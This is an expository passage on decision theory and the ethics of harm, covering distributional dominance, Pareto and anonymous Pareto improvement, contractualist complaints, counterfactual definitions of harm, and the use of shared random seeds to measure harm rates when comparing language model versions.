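Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, gives a deeper reason for it, using a version about value itself rather than preferences. A donor must choose between funding 50 extra free meals a day for homeless people and funding an arts program at a school in a poor area, and neither is better than the other. One charity's office is to the east and the other's is to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which. A traveller with a heavy suitcase is walking east and would welcome a lift. The question is whether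 the donor must therefore drive east.

Schoenfield thinks the donor isn't required to go east. The donor is certain that going east won't produce a better result than going west, because the small favour to the traveller isn't enough to make either charity's project better than the other's. Expected value is only a tool for obtaining actual value under uncertainty, so Schoenfield says that a theory requiring the donor to go east has an "expected-value fetish". It is like a doctor who insists on spinach over kale when everyone knows that neither is healthier.

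Francis and Gustafsson reply first that we can't always adopt the attitudes of our better-informed selves. Suppose one ticket wins a prize on heads and another wins the same prize on tails. You should be indifferent between them before the toss, even though you know you won't be afterwards. Or suppose you can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet at all. You know that your informed self would rank not betting below one of the two bets, but not betting may still be the only rational choice. So the defender of the left box has to explain why a *lack* of preference should carry over when these other attitudes don't.

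Schoenfield would explain this by saying that only the value of the final outcome is at stake. Francis and Gustafsson agree that final outcomes are what matters, but they think a state still counts when you prefer neither of its possible outcomes. In one of their cases, a coin decides whether you become a lawyer, which pays better, or a poet, which is more fulfilling. The baseline makes you a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. The new gamble reverses this and adds a dollar to your salary in both careers. If lawyers earn $50,000 more than poets, the baseline pays $49,999 more on heads and the new gamble pays $50,001 more on tails. The differences in fulfilment cancel out, and the differences in pay favour the new gamble. You have no overall preference in either state, but the considerations in the two states together give you a reason to choose the new gamble.

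A choice between job contracts illustrates the point without any sweetening. One option is a contract offering $160,000 and 35 days of vacation. The other is a gamble with an even chance of a contract offering $100,000 and 55 days or one offering $200,000 and 5 days. You might not prefer the first contract to either of the other two taken alone. But the gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so if you value money and days linearly, you would presumably prefer the first contract to the gamble.

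Bales and colleagues had already warned against adding up separate considerations in this way. In their counterexample, a charity offers someone whose possessions have burned a choice of two closed boxes. A coin toss that they didn't see settled the contents:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | suit-shop voucher, a suit and $1 | casual-clothes voucher and $1 |
| Left box | casual-clothes voucher and a suit | suit-shop voucher |

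Each box gives the same chance of each voucher and of the suit, and the right box adds a dollar. But this person wants casual clothes together with one suit far more than any other combination, and only the left box can provide it. Valuing each item separately and adding up the values gives the wrong answer when the value of one item depends on another. The lawyer and poet case avoids this problem as long as an extra dollar is worth having in either career. But the example shows that the appeal to considerations can't prove distributional dominance in general, because it needs an assumption about how the considerations combine.

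### Ranking gambles state by state

Francis and Gustafsson also attack the idea that a state with no preference is neutral. If it were, any state in which there *is* a preference should decide the matter. That would support a stronger principle, which they call Strict Statewise Maximality: if one gamble's outcome is preferred in some state and the other's is not preferred in any, you must prefer the first gamble. Now consider three gambles over three equally likely states:

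| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | ski + $1 | beach | ski |
| Gamble 2 | ski | ski + $1 | beach |
| Gamble 3 | beach | ski | ski + $1 |

Comparing gambles 1 and 2, the chooser prefers one outcome to the other only in state 1, where gamble 1 has the extra dollar. So the strict principle ranks gamble 1 above gamble 2. In the same way, it ranks gamble 2 above gamble 3 because of state 2, and gamble 3 above gamble 1 because of state 3. The chooser therefore has to prefer each gamble to the next in a cycle, even though all three give the same chances of the same outcomes.

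The cycle refutes the strict principle but not Statewise Maximality, which allows the chooser to have no preference among the three gambles. Bales and colleagues base their argument on the permissive principle, although they also find a strict one attractive. Someone who accepts only the permissive principle has to explain why the chooser need not prefer a gamble that might turn out better and can't turn out worse.

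A rule that compares gambles by counting the states in which each pays more can cycle even when preferences are complete. Among the earlier gambles that pay (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2), the second pays more than the first in two of the three states, the third pays more than the second in two, and the first pays more than the third in two. The tuberculosis treatments produced the same kind of cycle. The regret-averse chooser's cycle runs in the opposite direction, because the squaring rule gives the one large loss more weight than the two small gains.

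### Apples, oranges and poison

Francis and Gustafsson support the right box with another argument, which doesn't require adding up considerations. Someone is coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes if they don't mind which face of a fair coin brings which outcome. The argument starts with outcomes that are easy to compare, since an apple is better than poison in every way, and so is an orange. Surely nobody facing a fair coin flip between an apple and poison minds whether the apple comes on heads or tails, and the same goes for an orange and poison.

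To get from there to apples and oranges, consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | apple | orange | poison |
| Gamble 2 | poison | orange | apple |
| Gamble 3 | orange | poison | apple |
| Gamble 4 | orange | apple | poison |

Each gamble differs from the next by one swap between poison and a fruit, while the outcome in the remaining state stays the same. The Sure-Thing Principle lets us ignore a state in which two gambles have the same outcome, so the chooser must be indifferent between gambles 1 and 2, between 2 and 3, and between 3 and 4. By transitivity, they are indifferent between 1 and 4. Both of those gambles give poison in state 3, so we can ignore that state, which leaves only a swap of the apple and the orange. The chooser must therefore be coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the orange, even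 if they cannot say which is better.

The same reasoning applies to the vacations. If the chooser doesn't mind swapping the two vouchers between the states, the left box is as good as a swapped left box, which contains the same voucher as the right box in each state. The right box contains an extra dollar in both states, so it is better than the swapped box and therefore better than the original left box.

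A defender of the left box can still reject one of the premises. Some people's choices in Maurice Allais's examples violate the Sure-Thing Principle, and some philosophers consider those choices rational. Francis and Gustafsson disagree, though they concede that transitivity may be less compelling when preferences have gaps. But rejecting the starting point would mean caring which face of a coin brings the apple and which the poison, which would undermine almost all reasoning from probabilities. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also supports distributional dominance. The dispute is unlikely to end with a theory that satisfies everyone, since *Hard Choices Made Harder* proves that no decision theory for preferences with gaps can meet all of a handful of individually plausible constraints.

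The puzzle of the two boxes can't arise if the chooser's preferences are complete, meaning that they can rank every pair of outcomes. If such a person doesn't prefer one outcome to another, the first is at most as good as the second. Statewise Maximality then follows from ordinary statewise dominance and no longer conflicts with distributional dominance. So there is a strong case that distributional dominance is enough for one person who has complete and transitive preferences and cares only about final outcomes. They don't need to know in which states the new gamble would do worse, because all the states are possible futures of the same person. Swapping outcomes between different people, by contrast, changes who bears the loss.

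## Pareto improvement and doing no harm to anyone

The person rolling the ten-sided die can accept the risk of losing half a point on nine of the faces because the tenth would bring a gain of 9.5. If the ten faces are ten people, nobody has that reason to accept a loss. User 7 loses half a point and never had a chance of the 9.5 points, which go to user 1.

### Pareto improvement, with and without names

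A change is a Pareto improvement if at least one user gains and nobody loses. Giving every user half a point meets this definition, but lifting user 1 to the top at everyone else's expense does not.

The philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed a weaker test, the Suppes grading principle. In the version in *Rank-dominance in income distributions*, one set of incomes grades above another if we can match people across the two sets, one to one, so that everyone in the first has at least as much as their match in the second. If x(i) is person i's baseline outcome and y(i) their new one, some permutation σ of the people must satisfy

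y(i) ≥ x(σ(i)) for every person i

Pareto improvement also requires us to match each user's new score with their own old score. The policy that lifts user 1 passes the weaker test if we match user 1's new score with user 10's old one, and each other user's new score with the old score of the user just before them.

*On evaluating income distributions* (Saposnik, 1983) shows that the principle is equivalent to rank dominance, which is distributional dominance between groups of the same size. So a policy that dominates the baseline is an anonymous Pareto improvement if the two distributions differ.

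Saposnik also asked when the two tests rule out the same options. An option is Pareto optimal if no available alternative is a Pareto improvement on it. Any option that passes the anonymous test is Pareto optimal, but the converse requires a symmetry condition on the available options, which Saposnik calls equal opportunity. Suppose that whenever a distribution is available, so is every reshuffling of it among the people. Then if an available option dominates the baseline, some available reshuffling of that option leaves nobody worse off. Without this symmetry, the baseline can be Pareto optimal and still fail the anonymous test, as it does when a developer can lift user 1 but cannot give everyone half a point.

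### Prospects and results

Before a policy takes effect, each person faces a prospect, which is the set of outcomes they might get and the chance of each. Afterwards, each person has a result, which is the outcome they actually got. A policy can improve everyone's prospects and still leave most people with worse results than they would have had without it.

Saposnik (1988), in *The distribution of income, incomplete information and the rank and Pareto criteria*, connects rank dominance to Pareto improvement. If people maximise expected utility and are unsure of their own positions, a rank-dominating distribution raises everyone's expected utility. This holds whatever each user's chances of landing in each place, as long as those chances are the same under both policies. The result doesn't cover user 7, who knows that they will drop a place and so has different chances under the two policies.

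| Test | Lift user 1, everyone else loses 0.5 | Everyone gains 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto improvement in results | no | yes |
| Anonymous Pareto improvement | yes | yes |
| Better prospects for users equally likely to be in any row | yes | yes |
| No worse prospects for users who know their row | no | yes |

Whether the first policy improves everyone's prospects therefore depends on what the users know, or on what the evaluator pretends they don't know.

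Suppose that users know their baseline scores and the developer holds a real lottery in which one user gains 9.5 points and the other nine lose half a point each. Each user's expected change is 0.1 × 9.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = +0.5 points. Nine users will still lose, but unlike in a pretended lottery, every user has a genuine chance of winning. Some could still reasonably refuse. If they value scores by their logarithm, users 1, 2 and 3 prefer to keep what they have, because half a point matters a great deal to someone with so few, while the other seven accept.

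### Following places or following people

The same distinction arises when economists ask who gains from growth. A growth incidence curve shows how much income grew at each percentile between two dates. If the curve is above zero everywhere, the later distribution dominates the earlier one. Jenkins and Van Kerm (2011) report in *Trends in individual income growth* that, in Britain over the four years to 2002/03, income grew by almost 14% at the median, 17% at the 15th percentile and closer to 10% from the 75th percentile up. But the people at the 15th percentile in 2002/03 were not the same people as four years earlier.

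To follow people, researchers need to survey the same individuals at both dates. They can then plot a *non-anonymous* growth incidence curve, which shows average income growth by people's income rank in the first year. In the ten-user example, the ordinary curve runs from +50% at the bottom to +5% at the top. The non-anonymous curve starts at +950% for user 1, drops to −25% for user 2 and rises to −5% for user 10.

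Even the question of what happened to the poorest has three answers here. The lowest score rose by 0.5, the user who started with the lowest score gained 9.5, and the user who ended with it lost 0.5. Lo Bue and Palmisano (2019), in *The individual poverty incidence of growth*, see no general reason to care more about those who were poor at the start than about those who are poor at the end. Early poverty can damage later living standards, but poverty may also matter more towards the end of life.

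The study followed 19,702 Indonesians from 1993 to 2000. Average spending per person, adjusted for prices, grew by about 5.5% a year. If people count as poor when they spend less than half the median, 14.0% were poor in 1993 and 12.4% in 2000. If the only outcomes are poor and not poor, the later distribution dominates the earlier one. Yet 7.4% of people had become poor, while 9.0% had escaped poverty and 5.0% were poor in both years. From 2007 to 2014, average spending again grew by more than 5% a year, but the poverty rate barely moved, because 7.6% of people became poor and 7.5% escaped poverty.

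The newly poor fell behind the median, but not all of them had less to spend. The poverty line rose by 39% between 1993 and 2000, so a person whose spending grew by 20% could drop below it. These figures also do not give a harm rate for growth as a policy, because they compare people with their own past rather than with how they would have fared without the growth.

The two kinds of curve can support opposite conclusions. *On the social welfare interpretation of growth incidence curves* (Berman and Bourguignon, 2023) examines Americans who were 30 to 40 years old in 1980 and worked full time. Over the next ten years, earnings grew faster at the top of the ranking than at the bottom, so inequality rose. But workers who *started* near the bottom tended to have faster average growth than those who started near the top. By the paper's welfare tests, the non-anonymous curve shows an unambiguous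 improvement and the ordinary curve shows the opposite. Berman and Bourguignon suspect that the non-anonymous curve may give too much weight to people changing places in the ranking.

There is also a statistical reason for caution, because someone with an unusually bad first year, or whose income the survey understated that year, will probably appear to do better later. Jenkins and Van Kerm averaged incomes over three years to reduce this effect. A non-anonymous curve can still conceal losses, because it averages over everyone who started at the same income. If half of the people at some income gain 50% and the other half lose 30%, the curve shows growth of 10%.

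In *Non-anonymous growth incidence curves, Income mobility and social welfare dominance*, Bourguignon (2011) concluded that the "status quo matters", so an evaluation of growth should use people's initial incomes as well as their final ones. Anyone who accepts anonymity has to reject this conclusion.

### The case for ignoring who is who

The argument for anonymity has the same form as the argument about relabelling the coin, with people in place of states.

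1. A given score is worth as much to one user as to another.
2. If users swap scores, the overall result is exactly as good as before.
3. If every user's score rises, the overall result is better.
4. Anything better than one of two equally good results is also better than the other.

Reshuffling the baseline's scores leaves it equally good, by the second premise, which relies on the first. The policy that raises user 1's score gives everyone half a point more than one of these reshuffled baselines does, so it is better than the original baseline by the third and fourth premises.

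The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known defence of the second premise in the 1950s. He proposed that to judge impartially what is best for a group, you should imagine having an equal chance of being anyone in it. A swap of scores then makes no difference to you. Harsanyi concluded that you should maximise average utility, while the philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment to conclude that you should look first at the worst position. Both approaches favour a policy that dominates another, because it improves every place in the ranking, including the worst. Saposnik traces the rank-dominance condition to Rawls's work.

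The first premise is easy to overlook. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) points out that the usual anonymity axiom is too strong unless we can compare one person's well-being with another's. Suppose the scores are satisfaction ratings and user 1 gives numbers ten times as high as other people would for the same satisfaction. Dividing user 1's ratings by ten turns 1 into 0.1 and 10.5 into 1.05. User 1 still gains and the other nine still lose, so the harm rate is still 90%. But the second-lowest score is now 2 under the baseline and 1.5 under the new policy, so the new policy no longer dominates. Increasing changes of scale are guaranteed to preserve distributional dominance only if everyone's scale changes in the same way. They preserve Pareto improvement and the harm rate even if each person's scale changes differently. This is a minor worry if the outcome is money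 or survival, but a serious one if it is a rating that people give by their own standards.

Critics can also accept impartiality and reject the second premise. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) distinguishes anonymity from the weaker requirement that relabeling the people in the same way in both options must not change the ranking of the options. Pareto comparisons meet this requirement. They give no user special treatment, but they do match each user's old score with that same user's new score.

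With infinitely many people, anonymity and Pareto improvement can contradict each other. Suppose there is a person at every whole number, positive and negative, and everyone from 0 upwards has 1 point while everyone below 0 has none. If all the scores shift one place to the right, person 0 loses a point and nobody else's score changes, so the result is worse by the Pareto test. But the shift only reshuffles the scores, so anonymity requires the two outcomes to be equally good. This contradiction cannot arise in a finite population, because any reshuffling that hurts someone also helps someone else.

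### Separate people and their complaints

Rawls objected to utilitarianism mainly because it treats a society as if it were one person. Someone can sensibly put up with a painful visit to the dentist to have healthy teeth later, because the same person gets the benefit. But when user 7 gives up half a point so that user 1 can have 9.5, user 7 gets nothing back. Harsanyi asks us to imagine having an equal chance of being anyone, but that doesn't help user 7, who never had that chance.

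A defender of anonymity can agree that nobody has compensated user 7 and claim only that the overall result is better. Keeping the baseline also means that someone loses out, since user 1 stays at 1 point when 10.5 was available. The fact that they are separate people doesn't determine which of them should bear the loss.

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is a way to choose between options without adding up gains and losses across people. It compares the complaints that each person could make against each option, and rejects the option that faces the strongest complaint. A simple version measures a complaint by the points at stake for the person making it. The table applies this version to three policies with the same outcome distribution, 1.5 to 10.5.

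| New policy | Harm rate | Largest loss if adopted | Largest gain missed if not adopted | Strongest complaint is against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains 0.5 | 0% | none | 0.5 | the baseline |
| User 1 gains 9.5, everyone else loses 0.5 | 90% | 0.5 | 9.5 | the baseline |
| User 10 loses 8.5, everyone else gains 1.5 | 10% | 8.5 | 1.5 | the new policy |

So respect for separate people counts against the policy that harms a single user badly, not the one that harms nine users out of ten. The last row is less clear-cut because Scanlon also gives weight to how badly off the person complaining would be. User 10 would end up with 1.5 points, but user 1 has only 1 under the baseline. Either way, the number of users harmed has little effect on the conclusion.

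Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) argues that we should generally judge complaints by people's prospects. Suppose nobody can tell in advance who will be in row 10. Each user then has a nine-in-ten chance of gaining 1.5 points and a one-in-ten chance of losing 8.5, for an expected gain of half a point. We justify a vaccination programme to each participant in the same way, although in a large population it will almost certainly injure someone.

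The same reasoning seems to allow a lottery that picks a few people for lethal medical experiments, provided the research lowers everyone's overall risk of death. Frick answers this objection by requiring each stage of the plan to be justifiable. After the draw, the experimenters must perform a lethal experiment on an identified person who no longer has anything to gain. A vaccination programme with rare side effects has no such stage. If Frick is right, everyone's good prospects beforehand are a weaker defence once the people in charge know who will lose and can still stop.

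In his work on the ethics of risk, Sven Ove Hansson presumes that people have a right not to face risks that others create. In his view, a favourable balance of total benefits over total risks is not enough to justify imposing a risk on someone. He considers it acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but each also benefits from being able to drive.

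Hansson's condition applies more naturally to a series of policies than to a single one. When each update improves outcomes for whichever user is worst off, someone who loses in one round can point to a later round in which they will gain, which they couldn't do if the same users lost every time.

### A veto for the status quo

A much simpler position is that no change may make anyone worse off. Almost no large reform could pass this test. If a change affects a million people and each has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of ending up worse off, we should expect it to harm about 100 of them. The chance that it harms no one is about e^(−100), which is effectively zero.

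The rule also favours whatever policy is already in place. It forbids moving from the baseline to the policy that lifts user 1, because that harms nine users, and it forbids moving back, because that would harm user 1. So whichever policy came first stays, however it got there. A monopolist could veto competition, and someone who benefits from a billing error could veto its correction.

One answer, proposed by Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks in 1939, is to count a change as an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. In the ten-user example, if points were transferable, user 1 could give half a point to each of the other nine, or 4.5 points in total. That would return the nine to their baseline scores and leave user 1 with 6, five more than before. If user 1 makes the transfer, the change and the transfer together are a Pareto improvement. If not, the other nine are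 still worse off, even though user 1 could have compensated them. Money can often be transferred, but health or a correct answer usually cannot. Compensation also requires knowing who lost.

Another option is a harm budget, which permits some harm but limits the amount. Algorithms can apply this limit when choosing a policy. A budget for the harm rate limits how many people lose, while a budget for average harm also takes into account how much they lose. The two measures can rank policies differently. Lifting user 1 causes the losers a total loss of 4.5 points, or 0.45 per user, with a harm rate of 90%. Dropping user 10 by 8.5 points causes a larger average harm, 0.85 per user, but a lower harm rate, 10%.

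### Measuring harm against a default

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines average harm formally and introduces it with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover.

Out of 1,000 patients, 500 would survive without treatment. Treatment 1 saves 300 of the others and kills nobody. Treatment 2 saves 400 of the others but kills 100 of the patients who would have lived, assuming it is equally likely to kill patients in either group. Both treatments raise the number of survivors to 800, so both dominate giving no treatment, but only treatment 1 leaves no patient worse off. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

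Their definition compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as no treatment or standard care. If X is a patient's outcome under the default, Y the same patient's outcome under the chosen action, and we measure utility by the outcome, then

expected harm = E[max(0, X − Y)]

expected benefit = E[max(0, Y − X)]

For each patient, one of the two terms is zero and the other is the size of the change, so benefit minus harm is the difference in average outcome. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0, and treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Someone who cares only about the average is indifferent between them.

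Richens and colleagues express a preference for treatment 1 by subtracting λ times the expected harm from the average outcome, where λ measures the decision maker's aversion to harm. The policy that raises user 1's outcome has a benefit of 0.95 points per user and a harm of 0.45, so it beats the baseline if λ is below about 1.1. The policy that lowers user 10's outcome by 8.5 points and raises everyone else's by 1.5 has a benefit of 1.35 and a harm of 0.85, so it beats the baseline only if λ is below about 0.6. The penalty can therefore distinguish between two policies with the same outcome distribution.

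Aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has made an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. An AI assistant could multiply the stake by up to 20, cancel the investment and return $80, or make a clever trade that adds $10 to the return whatever happens. A risk-averse assistant that penalises variance never chooses the clever trade, and it cancels the investment if it is cautious enough. A harm-averse assistant never reduces Alice's expected return, and it chooses the clever trade if it is harm-averse enough.

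A designer could avoid this problem for these two treatments, with these probabilities, by scoring deaths after treatment 2 more severely than deaths after treatment 1. But Richens and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that any objective based only on actions and actual outcomes can fail when the outcome probabilities change. For some change, maximising the objective permits a needlessly harmful action, even after retraining in the new conditions. An action is needlessly harmful if another action has at least as high an expected utility and less expected harm.

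In a model of the drug aripiprazole fitted to trial data, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%. The size of the reduction in harm depends on the model's assumptions about how each treated patient would have done without the drug, which the trials could not observe.

The choice of default matters a great deal, because the default by definition harms no one. Suppose two treatments each save 80% of patients, and a patient's response to one is independent of their response to the other. If treatment 1 is the default, treatment 2 harms the 16% of patients who would survive treatment 1 but die under treatment 2 (80% × 20%). If treatment 2 is the default, treatment 1 also harms 16%.

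Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, consider this last consequence a mistake. A doctor who follows the clinical guidelines may prescribe a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor counts as having done no harm, even though the drug made the patient much worse off.

A second criticism is that a plain comparison of outcomes misses harm when there is a back-up cause. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body that would have killed him anyway. He would be dead with or without the heart attack, so the comparison shows no harm from it. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that lets us hold some facts fixed while we change others. If we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill Batman and take away the heart attack,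 he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. In the same way, a new treatment could have a harm rate of zero and still kill many patients, if the old treatment would have killed the same patients in some other way.

Their definition also replaces the default action with a default *utility*, the level that a person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if their outcome is below that level and taking the action rather than some alternative caused that outcome rather than a better one. This distinguishes harm from a failure to benefit. If Batman doesn't give Robin golf clubs, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but he had no reason to expect the clubs. A waiter in the United States who gets no tip has a better case for having been harmed, because tips are an expected part of a waiter's income.

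Suppose the ten users can reasonably expect 5 points. A policy that improves user 1's outcome then harms users 2 to 5, who each lose half a point and end up below 5. It doesn't harm users 6 to 10, who also lose half a point but still have more than 5. Keeping the baseline harms user 1, who stays at 1 point when another policy would have given them 10.5. The baseline therefore no longer has special status, because keeping it can also harm someone.

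People can still disagree about which alternatives to include. In another example, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid hitting a stationary car, and its driver, Bob, is injured. The manufacturer compares the swerve with doing nothing, which would have injured Bob more severely. Bob compares it with alerting him, which he claims would have let him avoid both the fence and the car. Beckers and colleagues do not say who is right, but under their definition, the dispute is about whether the alert belongs among the car's options.

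Richens and colleagues have a more general version of their definition that follows particular causal paths and gives the right answer in the Batman case. Beckers and colleagues accept this, but object that the modeller can choose the paths to suit the result. Richens and colleagues reply that some harmless actions count as harmful under the rival definition, and that it is too hard to compute except in small models, so it could not be used for the range of doses in the aripiprazole example. Beckers and colleagues expect that the models people need for judging harm will usually be small. That is plausible for a dispute about one driver or one patient. For comparing two policies over thousands of cases, the simple average of losses is more practical, although calculating it exactly requires knowing each case's outcome under both policies.

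## What would have happened to the same case, and whether it can be known

The harm rate compares each case's outcome under the baseline with the same case's outcome under the new policy. The tables so far have listed both outcomes in each row, as if we could watch user 7 under the baseline and then again under the new policy. To fill in such a table for real cases, we have to decide what stays the same between the two runs.

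With a chatbot, we can at least ask the old and new versions the same question. But most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same version can answer a question well on the first try and badly on the second. If the old version gives a good answer and the new version gives a bad one, the cause may be the update or just chance. To rule out chance, we would have to keep the randomness the same for both versions, and it isn't obvious what that means for two systems that behave differently.

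### The same luck

A structural causal model gives it a definite meaning. Such a model is a set of equations in which each quantity depends on its causes and on random inputs from outside the model. For an episode, the equations boil down to

outcome = f(policy, starting situation, U)

where U stands for all the random inputs, including any that the policy uses to make its own choices. Once we fix the policy, the starting situation and U, only one outcome is possible. Two policies then face the same episode if they have the same starting situation and the same U.

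Here is a problem with a single step. The baseline pulls lever A on a machine, which pays 1 point half of the time and nothing otherwise. The new policy pulls lever B, which pays 1.1 points half of the time and 0.1 otherwise, so it dominates the baseline distributionally. The machine tosses a fair coin out of sight to decide what to pay. At least three machines fit this description:

| | Lever A pays 1 if | Lever B pays 1.1 if | Harm rate |
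|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | the coin lands heads | the coin lands heads | 0% |
| Machine 2 | the coin lands heads | the coin lands tails | 50% |
| Machine 3 | the coin lands heads | a second coin lands heads | 25% |

On machine 2, every toss that lands heads would have earned 1 point under the baseline and earns 0.1 under the new policy. A player who pulls one lever per toss can find out which machine it is only by opening it, even after a million plays, because each lever gives points equally often on all three machines.

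### Language models with shared random numbers

We can inspect how a language model produces an answer. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a piece of code called a sampler uses random numbers to pick one. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had different models write their answers with the same random numbers, which only requires giving them the same random seed. Each model still gives every possible answer as often as before. The shared numbers change only how one model's answers are paired with another's, so this is a coupling.

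Their sampler draws a random number for each possible token, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. If two models share these numbers, a token that gets a lucky draw with one model gets the same draw with the other. The sampler also has counterfactual stability, meaning that swapping one model for another can change the pick only to a token whose probability has grown by a larger factor than the original pick's.

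Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the old model is right 40% of the time and the new one 50%. If both models use the same random numbers, a right answer never turns into a wrong one, because the right answer has become more likely and the wrong one less likely. The new model then does better in 10% of runs and the same in the rest. With independent random numbers, it does worse in 20% of runs (40% × 50%) and better in 30% (60% × 50%). The net gain is 10 percentage points either way, but the harm rate is 0% with shared random numbers and 20% with independent ones.

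The choice can even change which model ranks first. In another example by Corvelo Benz and colleagues, three models answer two questions of this kind, and each model's score is its average rate of outright wins against the other two.

| | Right on question 1 | Right on question 2 | Right on average | Win rate, independent numbers | Win rate, shared numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 100% | 70% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
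| Model 2 | 48% | 90% | 69% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| Model 3 | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

Model 1 ranks last with independent random numbers and first with shared ones. Corvelo Benz and colleagues conclude that a model's apparent lead in existing rankings may come from the randomness of text generation. The scoring rule also contributes, because it ignores ties. When answers are simply right or wrong, one model's win rate minus its loss rate against another always equals the difference in their success rates, however we pair the runs. If a tie counted as half a win, both methods would rank model 1 first, model 3 second and model 2 last, matching their average success rates.

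Corvelo Benz and colleagues ran their first experiments on a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Using the same random numbers for two models doesn't change the expected gap in their accuracy, but it makes the gap easier to measure because some of the random variation cancels out. Reaching the same precision took 40% fewer samples for two small Llama models on questions about college computer science, and up to 75% fewer for models that were more similar.

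They then gave six Llama models 500 open-ended questions from a chatbot website, ran each question with ten random seeds and had GPT-4o judge the answers in pairs. One model had eight billion parameters, and another was the same model compressed to store each parameter in eight bits. With independent random numbers, these two won 38.6% and 38.3% of their comparisons, a statistical tie for first place. With shared random numbers, they won 36.7% and 35.6%, which put the original alone in first place. Ties in comparisons between the two rose by 24%.

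Even with a shared seed, "the same luck" can still mean different things, because samplers turn random numbers into tokens in different ways. Suppose A is the right answer to a question and B and C are wrong. The old model gives A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%, and the new model with probabilities of 55%, 35% and 10%. A common type of sampler lays the answers end to end on a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability and picks the one where a random number lands. If A comes first on the line, the old model is right for numbers up to 0.5 and the new one for numbers up to 0.55, so the harm rate is zero. If the order is B, A, C, the old model is right between 0.2 and 0.7 and the new one between 0.35 and 0.9. Between 0.2 and 0.35, the old model is right and the new one is wrong, so the harm rate is 15%. The sampler that Corvelo Benz and colleagues used would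 give a harm rate of about 5%.

Users would see the same mix of answers in all three cases. The harm rate under a shared seed therefore depends partly on the sampler, and a developer could change it by reordering a list. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that their sampler is the default in PyTorch, a popular software library. But they accept that counterfactual stability isn't always appropriate and must be justified by knowledge of the subject.

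### Is there a fact of the matter?

We can't rerun a patient's case under another treatment with the same random seed. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of structural causal models, holds that we should still care what would have happened under that treatment. *Do the math*, which Pearl co-wrote, calls for asking whether a therapy that works on average may fail for a particular individual.

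Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, consider this approach "dangerously misguided". In their view, it makes sense to speak of the result a treated patient would have had without treatment only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics determine everything that will happen. Even then, nobody could use that result, because doctors have to make predictions from limited information. *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, supports Spiegelman's similar view that outcomes in the real world are random.

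Dawid and Senn also make an ethical argument for treating everyone. In their example, 49% of patients recover with a drug and 21% without it, so treating everyone produces the most recoveries, and a doctor who withholds the drug for fear of harming someone will have fewer patients recover. This is a strong argument when caution leads to more deaths, but it doesn't apply to cases like the two treatments that each left 80% of patients alive, where choosing the one that kills nobody doesn't reduce the number of survivors.

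Anyone who rejects definite "would have" outcomes also has to give up the harm rate. Greenland and colleagues note that Dawid's alternative framework lacks the structure to express a proportion harmed, though it can still express chances. If every patient's chance of recovery is 21% without the drug and 49% with it, and nothing else about the patient settles the result, then the drug improves everyone's chances, and the number of cases with worse chances under the new policy is zero. Pearl's followers would say that up to 21% of these patients might still have recovered only without the drug, but it is hard to see what that claim could refer to if the remaining uncertainty is pure chance.

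### When the runs drift apart

Even with the same seed, two runs of a long episode can stop being comparable. For example, suppose a simulation of a customer-service agent uses one random number for each event, and the new policy asks an extra question at step 4. The fourth random number, which decided whether a payment went through in the baseline's run, now decides how the customer answers, and every later number also goes to a different event.

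A programmer can prevent this by reserving a random number for each event, so that the payment uses the same number whenever it happens. But once the conversations diverge, many events in one have no counterpart in the other. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that even with shared random numbers, very different models had essentially uncorrelated scores on benchmark questions, which made the coupled runs equivalent to independent ones. Over a long episode, having the same luck may mean little more than starting from the same situation.

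### When the users change

A new policy can also change who the users are. Someone who signs up because of an update has no outcome under the baseline, and someone who leaves because of it is missing from the new figures. In the ten-user example, suppose users 1 to 5 find the new product so bad that they quit. Users 6, 7 and 8 lose half a point each, and users 9 and 10 keep their scores, so the remaining scores are 5.5, 6.5, 7.5, 9 and 10. At every pass mark, the share of users who pass is at least as large as it was under the baseline, yet three of the five remaining users are worse off and nobody is better off.

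The solution is to settle the list of users before the change and score everyone on it, including those who leave. Kallus warns that a harm rate applies only to the population studied. If an experiment enrolled too few people of some kind, researchers can give those people more weight, provided they know what sets them apart. If they don't know, the harm rate in the wider population becomes even more uncertain.

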